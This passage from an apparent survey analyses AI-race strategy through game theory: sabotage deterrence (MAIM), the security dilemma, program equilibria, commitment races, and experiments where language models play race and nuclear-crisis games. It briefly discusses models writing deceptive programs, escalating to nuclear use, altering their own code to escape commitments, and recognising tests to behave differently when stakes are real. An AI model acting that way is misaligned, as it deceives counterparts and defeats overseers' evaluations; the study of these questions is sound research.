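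Fear of escalation is the strongest reason to doubt the second premise. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. Suppose China assigns a loss of 50 to being dominated, 100 to a world war, and zero to successful sabotage. If the United States is 60 percent likely to back down, sabotage has an expected loss of 40 and China should attack. If the United States is 45 percent likely to back down, the expected loss is 55 and China should submit. In this example, China's threat is credible only if it thinks the United States is more likely than not to back down.

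Rivals also have no obvious moment to attack. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and that MAIM in its present form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence. The leader could add computing power gradually and never take a step that seemed to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja draw a red line at a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation without human researchers. They also think vague lines can deter. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. China could also start with minor sabotage and gradually show what it won't accept. This is a reasonable answer if progress is slow, but gradual signalling takes time that a fast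 jump might not allow.

As for the third premise, the United States might not back down if it could continue training in underground data centres or across many sites. It might also think China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. Delaney replies that most AI computing is still concentrated in a few places, and that protecting it would be slow and expensive. China could also claim to have hidden malicious code in an American training run. Even if the claim were false, the American military might hesitate to rely on the model.

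### When a threat of sabotage deters

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a problem that remains even if all three premises are true. A state loses about as much by stopping its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue.

Suppose dominance is worth A to the United States, slow development alongside China is worth 4, and a failed attempt after sabotage leaves it with x. If the chance of successful sabotage is q, the United States holds back when 4 is more than (1 − q)A + qx, which means that

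q > (A − 4)/(A − x)

| What sabotage leaves (x) | Chance needed if A = 10 | Chance needed if A = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, the same as restraint | No chance is enough | No chance is enough |
| 0 | 60% | 96% |
| −10 | 30% | 87% |

The first row shows Rehman and colleagues' objection. Sabotage deters a state only if it would leave that state worse off than restraint would. Delaney's first two premises imply a 42 percent chance of effective sabotage, which in this example is enough to deter only when A is 10 and x is −10. If a jump in capability made dominance ten times as valuable, 42 percent would not be enough even then, unless the jump also made China much more willing to attack.

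Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that kept trying. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less alarming methods to avoid an attack. They also expect repeated sabotage to reveal how determined each side is. These effects are plausible, but they would slow a race rather than deter states from starting one.

Sabotage also does little against better algorithms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips to keep shrinking the data centre a project needs, until there is no longer a large target to hit. They therefore think MAIM could delay AI but not stop it for good. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this, and hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can replace it with verifiable agreements.

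### What nuclear deterrence rested on

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear power can attack without suffering a devastating reply. This depends on a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of a state's weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's cities. Submarine-based weapons are especially likely to survive because submarines are hard to find. A state that can retaliate after being hit doesn't need to shoot first in a crisis, and its rival knows this.

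Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made retaliation reliable, and they argue that AI fails or may fail all of them. They assess AI development as a whole. The results are more mixed if we consider the time before a jump in capability separately from the time after it.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI before a jump | AI after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A missile launch | Weak, since progress comes in small steps | Clearer if AI does all the research |
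| Visible threat | Sensors detect launches | Data centres are visible, their use is not | Weaker if smaller centres are enough |
| Known attacker | Usually | Uncertain for cyberattacks | Weaker if AI can imitate another state |
| Means of reply survive | Yes, on submarines | Yes, including nuclear weapons | Uncertain |
| Reply works | Almost certainly | Likely against large data centres | Uncertain against AI-run defences |
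| Weapons stay under control | Mostly | Mostly, with some escapes | Uncertain |
| Both sides understand | Yes | Not yet | Perhaps too late |

A jump in AI capability could make the red line clearer but worsen most of the other conditions. The fourth row matters most, because nuclear weapons protect a country that falls behind in AI only as long as those weapons can survive an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM shouldn't be judged by these conditions. Sabotage would come before the threat matured, much as the United States has attacked Iran's nuclear programme, so MAIM doesn't need a surviving force that can retaliate. They add that it doesn't need a known attacker either, because a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. But they also want states to use early attacks to communicate their limits, and a state can communicate very little through an anonymous attack.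 The target might blame the wrong country or mistake sabotage for a technical fault.

Michael Mazarr of RAND accepts the same distinction but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence held during the Cold War because a first strike was futile, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. Mazarr and his colleagues warn that each side would watch the other's AI with near paranoia because it might have little time to act.

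Mazarr seems right about stability. A government with a second-strike force can wait when its information is poor, but waiting is risky under MAIM if a rival may soon be too strong to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fear of a rival's superintelligence would create pressure to act early with or without MAIM. That is true, but it shows only that MAIM might be better than an unregulated race, not that it would be safe.

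### Attack, defence and the security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave a more general account of such pressures in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

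The first condition is partly about cost. Suppose one state buys $100 of weapons and its rival wants enough to defend against them. If stopping each dollar of attack takes 50 cents of defence, the rival needs $50 of weapons, which pose little threat to the first state, and the buying can end there. If it takes two dollars, the rival needs $200 of weapons, the first state then needs $400 to defend against those, and both can keep arming without limit although neither wants war.

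The second condition, whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, determines whether a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful by buying only defensive weapons. Jervis thought the most dangerous world was one where attack has the advantage and the two look alike. The safest is one where defence has the advantage and the two look different. States may alarm each other but still be fairly secure when defence has the advantage and the two look alike. If attack has the advantage but looks different, a peaceful state at least gets a warning.

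Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meaning of "offense" and "defense". Missiles that can destroy only cities help to keep the peace, because they are useful for retaliation but poor at disarming a rival. A shield that protects cities can look like preparation for attack, because it would let its owner strike without fearing retaliation.

AI does poorly on the second condition, because the same models and data centres can serve civilian and military purposes. If the "AI cartel" discussed in the volume by Kreps and colleagues could separate these uses, AI would fall into a safer part of Jervis's scheme. A jump in capability could make them harder to separate, because a more general system has more civilian and military uses.

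Nobody knows yet whether AI favours attack or defence. Drexler is fairly optimistic about the long run and expects advanced AI to make strong, verifiably defensive weapons possible. But he expects provably secure software to come first, then inspection systems that depend on it, then a great increase in manufacturing, and finally the mass production of these weapons. He thinks rapid progress could shorten this sequence without changing its order, because each stage depends on earlier ones.

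If he is right about the order, his forecast is one of the few about technology that would still hold after a jump in AI capability. It also implies a dangerous interval in which governments could have powerful new means of attack before they had built enough defences. A faster transition would shorten that interval but leave less time to manage it.

### Making it safer to lose

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy is meant to reduce the importance of coming first through a resilient AI industry and defences against AI-enabled weapons. It is inspired by developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to keep as many options as possible in a world with advanced AI, but they don't want to slow the race.

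With the original numbers in the race model of Abraham and colleagues, a country that accelerates against a careful rival gains a quarter of the difference between the payoffs for first and second place. That gain is 2, which is more than the shared cost of 1. If better defences raised the American payoff for coming second from 2 to 7, the gain would fall to 0.75, and the United States would prefer to stay at the baseline pace if China did the same.

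However, if China's payoffs stayed the same, it would still accelerate regardless of what the United States did, and the best American reply would be to accelerate too. Resilience would stop the race only if it also made winning less valuable to China. If China could no longer dominate a well-defended United States, its payoff for coming first might fall from 10 to 5. Its gain from accelerating would then also be 0.75, and the game would become a stag hunt. So one country could improve both countries' incentives without a treaty, but it would still need to trust its rival to hold back.

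Mazarr's alternative to MAIM goes further, combining resilience with formal promises not to attack a rival's AI, better intelligence about its progress, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He proposes this because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country control. He admits that a single profound threshold could change the calculation. A sudden jump would leave dispersed data centres and backup power in place, but the promises would be the first part to fail, because a government that suddenly feared defeat would have a strong reason to break them.

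MAIM and Rideout imply opposite policies for protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protection that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because MAIM works only while each side can sabotage the other. Delaney adds that a government that favoured MAIM might build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and might deliberately stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Rideout would make data centres harder to disrupt.

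Jervis's argument explains the conflict. A protected data centre is a defence to its owner, but it looks like a missile shield to a rival that relies on sabotage, since it would let the owner bid for dominance safely. Protecting hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems is less threatening, because it makes a country harder to dominate but doesn't shield its own AI project. A government that wanted the benefits of Rideout without alarming its rivals could start with those systems.

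Resilience may also help a country in peacetime. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries compete partly over how much they benefit from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that manages these harms well could do better than one with slightly stronger models. This seems convincing for a long competition, but less so if a sudden jump in capability decides the outcome within months.

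A government would have to choose among these strategies before knowing whether being first brings a lasting advantage. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised an American president. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company claims to have reached it already. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. They also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such an advantage would last. Participants disagreed about the first-mover advantage even though they faced the same events, but an exercise can't show what a real president would do.

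## AI systems as the players

The players in the models so far are people, or the governments and companies they run. After a jump in capability, AI systems might take over some of these players' decisions, first as advisers and negotiators and later perhaps acting for themselves. This would change the form of the game and could also change how well game theory describes the players.

### Consistent agents with unfamiliar goals

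Game theorists usually assume that players rank outcomes consistently and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. People often fail to do either. AI agents might come closer, because inconsistent preferences can lose an agent money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for any swap it likes. If it starts with C, a trader can sell it B, then A, then C again, leaving it with what it started with and three dollars less. Training agents to make money would tend to remove such habits. If this is right, game theory might describe the players better after a jump in capability than before it.

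The argument has some weight, but it covers only mistakes that someone can exploit, and a consistent agent can want anything. In the race between two countries, a government that puts the shared cost c at 3 is in a stag hunt. An AI system that didn't mind humans losing control might put c at only 1, so it would accelerate no matter what its rival did, as in the original prisoner's dilemma. The inequality is the same as before, but nobody can fill in its terms without knowing what the AI system values.

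Consistency also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. In a stag hunt, two perfect maximisers can both hold back or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

### Programs that read each other

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, neither player can make its choice depend on the other's. AI systems might be able to, because they are programs. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file other programs can read. In its version of the game, each player submits a program. A shared computer lets each program read the other's text, then runs both. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

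Suppose both countries in the original race (with c = 1) submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, stay at baseline. Otherwise, accelerate." The programs are identical, so both countries stay at baseline and each gets 6. If one country submits anything else, its rival accelerates and the country that changed its program gets at most 5, so neither gains by changing. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium, even though the countries play only once and no court enforces a promise.

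The earlier result stands, because accelerating is still the better reply to any fixed choice by the rival. But the countries are now playing a different game, since they no longer make fixed choices.

In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport made an argument for cooperation that does not require the players to exchange programs. He argued that two fully rational players in the same position will reason alike, so each is in effect choosing between 6 for both and 5 for both. Decision theorists dispute this, and two human leaders are rarely that similar. The argument is more plausible for two copies of one AI system.

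Tennenholtz's equilibrium is easy to break. Programmers often leave comments that the computer ignores. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that one extra comment makes the two texts differ, and both programs then defect. Rival laboratories would be very unlikely to write identical code. They could agree on a list of acceptable programs, but someone would have to draw it up in advance.

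A program could instead simulate its rival to see what the rival does. If the rival does the same, each simulates the other simulating it, without end. A program can escape this loop by cooperating without simulating in a small random share of cases, so that every chain of simulations eventually stops. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study simulation-based programs in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. These programs are more robust than Tennenholtz's because they treat two rivals alike if the rivals act alike.

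### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of program texts with a mathematical proof. Its program FairBot reads its rival's code and searches for a proof that the rival will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no rival can defect against a cooperating FairBot.

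When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. They still cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem says that if a suitable formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can also prove S.

1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does.
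2. The second FairBot cooperates if A is provable, and the first cooperates if B is provable.
3. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, both programs cooperate, which makes "A and B" true.
4. The formal system can itself prove step 3. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates.

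This depends on what the programs do, so two FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely exploit that program. Barasz and colleagues count this as a flaw. Their PrudentBot corrects it by cooperating only if it can also prove that the rival would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows each program's payoff in the original race, where staying at baseline counts as cooperating.

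| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy | Against "always baseline" | Against "always accelerate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's program | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| FairBot | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| PrudentBot | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Real programs can't search for proofs forever. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that two FairBots with limited searches still cooperate if the limit is high enough, and reports that researchers have since checked this kind of cooperation by machine. But Barasz and colleagues note that such programs are often very inefficient. They also found obstacles to naming any one program as the best.

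### Too many stable outcomes

Conditional commitments don't have to be programs. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple who can each hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards any other lawyer. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching, and they settle peacefully.

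Some pairs of conditional promises cannot both be kept. If two shops each promise to charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by letting each commitment depend on the rival's commitment rather than on the rival's resulting action.

They then prove that suitable voluntary commitments can support a huge range of outcomes in any two-player game. Any outcome is an equilibrium if the players can reach it together, using a lottery if necessary, and each gets at least what it could secure against a hostile rival. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. The best-known ones concern repeated games, but here the players meet only once.

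In the original race, each country can guarantee itself 5 by accelerating, and without commitments the only equilibrium gives each country 5. Commitments make it possible for both to get 6, but they also create many other equilibria, so the theory predicts much less. For example, the countries could agree on a lottery in which both stay at baseline with probability two-thirds, and otherwise only Country 2 accelerates. Country 1 then expects 5 and Country 2 expects about 6.3. The same lottery with the roles swapped is also an equilibrium, as are many outcomes in between. If the players were AI systems, a strategist who could confidently forecast a race between human governments could predict only that each player would get at least 5.

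Kalai and colleagues studied what is mathematically possible, and they warn that their commitment devices may not be natural in real life. If AI systems could make such commitments, they could remove some causes of war. In the standard theory, a declining state can't believe a rising state's promise not to use its future strength, but with these devices the rising state could bind itself to that promise. Secrecy about strength and resolve might also become less of a problem. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to agents that can reveal private information on condition that the other side does something in return, and proves a folk theorem for them too.

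### Racing to commit

When many outcomes are stable, each player wants to fix the one that suits it best. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this can lead to a new kind of race, in which each player tries to commit before the others. An agent that cares only about the consequences of its actions gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse for it, so whoever commits first can dictate terms. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, but if both do so at the same time, they crash.

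Fearon's bargaining example shows how strong the temptation to commit can be. Two players divide $100, and fighting is worth $30 to each. Suppose they split the money evenly if neither commits to a demand. If only one commits to demanding $69, its rival can accept the remaining $31, which is $1 more than it would get from fighting. If both commit, they fight and get $30 each.

| | Rival waits | Rival commits |
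|---|---|---|
| **Commit to $69** | $69 | $30 |
| **Wait** | $50 | $31 |

Committing gains $19 if the rival waits and loses $1 if the rival has committed. A player who can't see what its rival has done should therefore commit unless it is more than 95 percent sure that the rival has committed. In the equilibrium where both players behave alike, each commits 95 percent of the time, so they fight about 90 percent of the time. Making fights more destructive wouldn't necessarily deter players from committing. If fighting left both with nothing, a player could demand $99 and should commit unless it was more than 98 percent sure that its rival had.

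Agents may also commit to principles that seem fair. In *The Commitment Races problem*, two AGIs each decide to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. Their mathematical definitions of fairness differ slightly, so when they meet years later, each sees the other's request as bullying and they go to war.

Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents might commit too early even if they foresaw this. They would benefit collectively from waiting, but each would still have a reason to commit before it had learned enough. He adds that an AI could make commitments that people can't by altering its own code. He isn't certain that early commitment is a serious problem. An agent could remove its rivals' incentive to commit early by refusing to give in to early commitments, but that refusal is itself a commitment, and it works only if rivals learn of it in time.

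Commitment races would give the first mover an advantage that doesn't come from better weapons or faster research. A laboratory with only a small lead in capability might still be the first to have systems that could make believable commitments.

### Knowing which code is running

All of this requires players who can check each other's code. Tennenholtz assumes a shared computer that both players trust to run the same files it shows them. Rival states have no such computer, so a government could show inspectors a cautious model and run a different one.

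Even the right model would be hard to check. A large neural network consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet read them well enough to prove what the network will do in a new situation. Two identical networks can also behave differently if their operators give them different instructions or tools. The flaw in OpenAI's monitoring showed that developers can't always be sure what their own systems are doing.

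An agent that can modify its own code to make a commitment can usually modify it again to escape that commitment. A rival who knows this has little reason to believe the commitment unless something outside the agent prevents further changes.

A network could get round the problem by writing a short, readable program that plays on its behalf. The program's choice then has to be carried out. Tennenholtz notes that his computer only determines which actions the players have chosen and need not carry them out itself. If the program's output is "stay at baseline", someone still has to enforce that at the data centres. Program equilibrium is therefore most realistic where computers also carry out the result, as in his example of two users who decide whether to share disk space. A treaty on the pace of AI development is much further from that case.

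A jump in capability could make commitments easier to verify, for example if AI systems learned to explain neural networks or to write provably secure software. It could also make deception easier. We can't use game theory to predict whether verification or deception would improve faster.

### How present models play an AI race

Experiments with language models give some evidence of how well current AI systems fit the theory. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses a game related to the race models of Han and colleagues. In each round, two companies choose between safe development, which advances them by 1.0, and unsafe development, which advances them by 1.5. Neither sees the other's choice until both have chosen. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the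 end wins a prize of 100, and the companies split it if they tie.

The companies also earn a small payoff each round. Each gets 1.0 if both play safe and 2.0 if both play unsafe. If only one plays unsafe, it gets 2.4 and its rival gets 0.6. The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned. The probability is the maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner played unsafe. The loser faces no setback and keeps its small payoffs.

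The table gives a company's expected payoff if both companies had to stick to one choice for the whole race.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, unsafe play is the better reply to either choice, and both companies do slightly better if both play unsafe than if both play safe. At 60 and 90 percent, the table is a stag hunt, in which each company does best by matching its rival and both do best if both play safe. In the actual game, companies can switch between rounds, which makes restraint harder. Even at 90 percent, a company that plays unsafe once against a rival that always plays safe has an expected payoff of about 97 instead of 59. Safe play therefore lasts only if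 companies respond to what their rivals do.

Pham and colleagues used an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread, as a benchmark. The table compares the model's predictions with how often five language models made unsafe choices.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
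| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

None of the AI models showed the sharp drop that the evolutionary model predicts between 60 and 90 percent. The three Gemini models did become more careful as the risk rose, but the two OpenAI models hardly responded to it.

Human players, whom Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had studied in the same game, played unsafe 56 percent of the time over the first five rounds. GPT-5.4-nano's average was similar, at 54 percent. But people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so and when they had fallen behind, while GPT-5.4-nano's choices showed no such dominant influence. People also varied more. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players, but only two in Claude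 Opus 5's play.

Claude Opus 5 is the best evidence for the view that AI agents will consistently maximise their payoffs. It almost always played unsafe when the risk was low and almost never did when the risk was high. Its average rate of unsafe play was 33 percent, which suggests that it also played safe at the middle risk level. If so, at each level it chose the option that gives the higher payoff when both companies make the same choice.

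But its choices also depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers varied how willing the company's executive was to take risks, Claude Opus 5's share of unsafe choices changed by 82 percentage points between the most cautious executive and the boldest. Other models' shares changed by between 51 and 98 points. This may be consistent behaviour, since an agent that faithfully serves a bold executive should take more risks. But it means that the structure of the race alone didn't determine the model's behaviour, and predicting it also required knowing what preferences the prompt gave the model.

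A model can also choose sensible moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. They didn't run this test on the Claude or Gemini models, which may have understood the game much better. The game is also very simplified. Its setbacks hurt only the winner, so the results can't show how the models would treat a catastrophe that everyone shares.

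### Simulated crises and submitted programs

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both leaders publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose a concession, even when losing.

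The same scenario led to very different results depending on which models played. In a scenario about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack, and the game ended after 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played it for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

GPT-5.2 also played differently under a deadline, winning 75 percent of its games against other models when there was one and losing all of them when there wasn't. Payne suspects that its training gave it a preference for restraint that certain defeat could override, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. Game theory offers a partial explanation, since a player that knows the game is about to end has less reason to protect its reputation. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from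 that of the other differences.

The crises seem to support the theory of preventive war, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. In every game about a shift in power, Payne found models reasoning about acting before the balance changed. However, at least some players read in the scenario that their opportunity might not come again. The models also learned from human writing, including a great deal of Cold War strategy, so their reasoning may repeat the theory rather than independently confirm it.

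*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) comes closest to testing program equilibrium. In it, language models wrote programs that played on their behalf and could read each other's code. Some of the programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive. Language models can therefore already play this kind of game, but letting programs read each other's code doesn't guarantee that they will play honestly.

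### From these models to later ones

A jump in capability could make these rates of risk-taking and escalation obsolete, and they may not even last from one version to the next. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano are small models from the same developer, with no jump in capability between them. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano played unsafe between 16 and 27 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano between 84 and 87 percent.

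The experiments are more useful as counterexamples, because they show that an AI system can play a game fluently without maximising the payoffs the game's designer specified, and that its training or instructions can matter more than the structure of the game. A later system might be a much better maximiser, but its developers would have to test that. They could reuse some of the experiments' methods, such as describing one game in several ways to see whether the system's choices change. But a capable system might recognise such a test and play differently when the stakes were real, so consistent choices would be weaker evidence in more capable systems.
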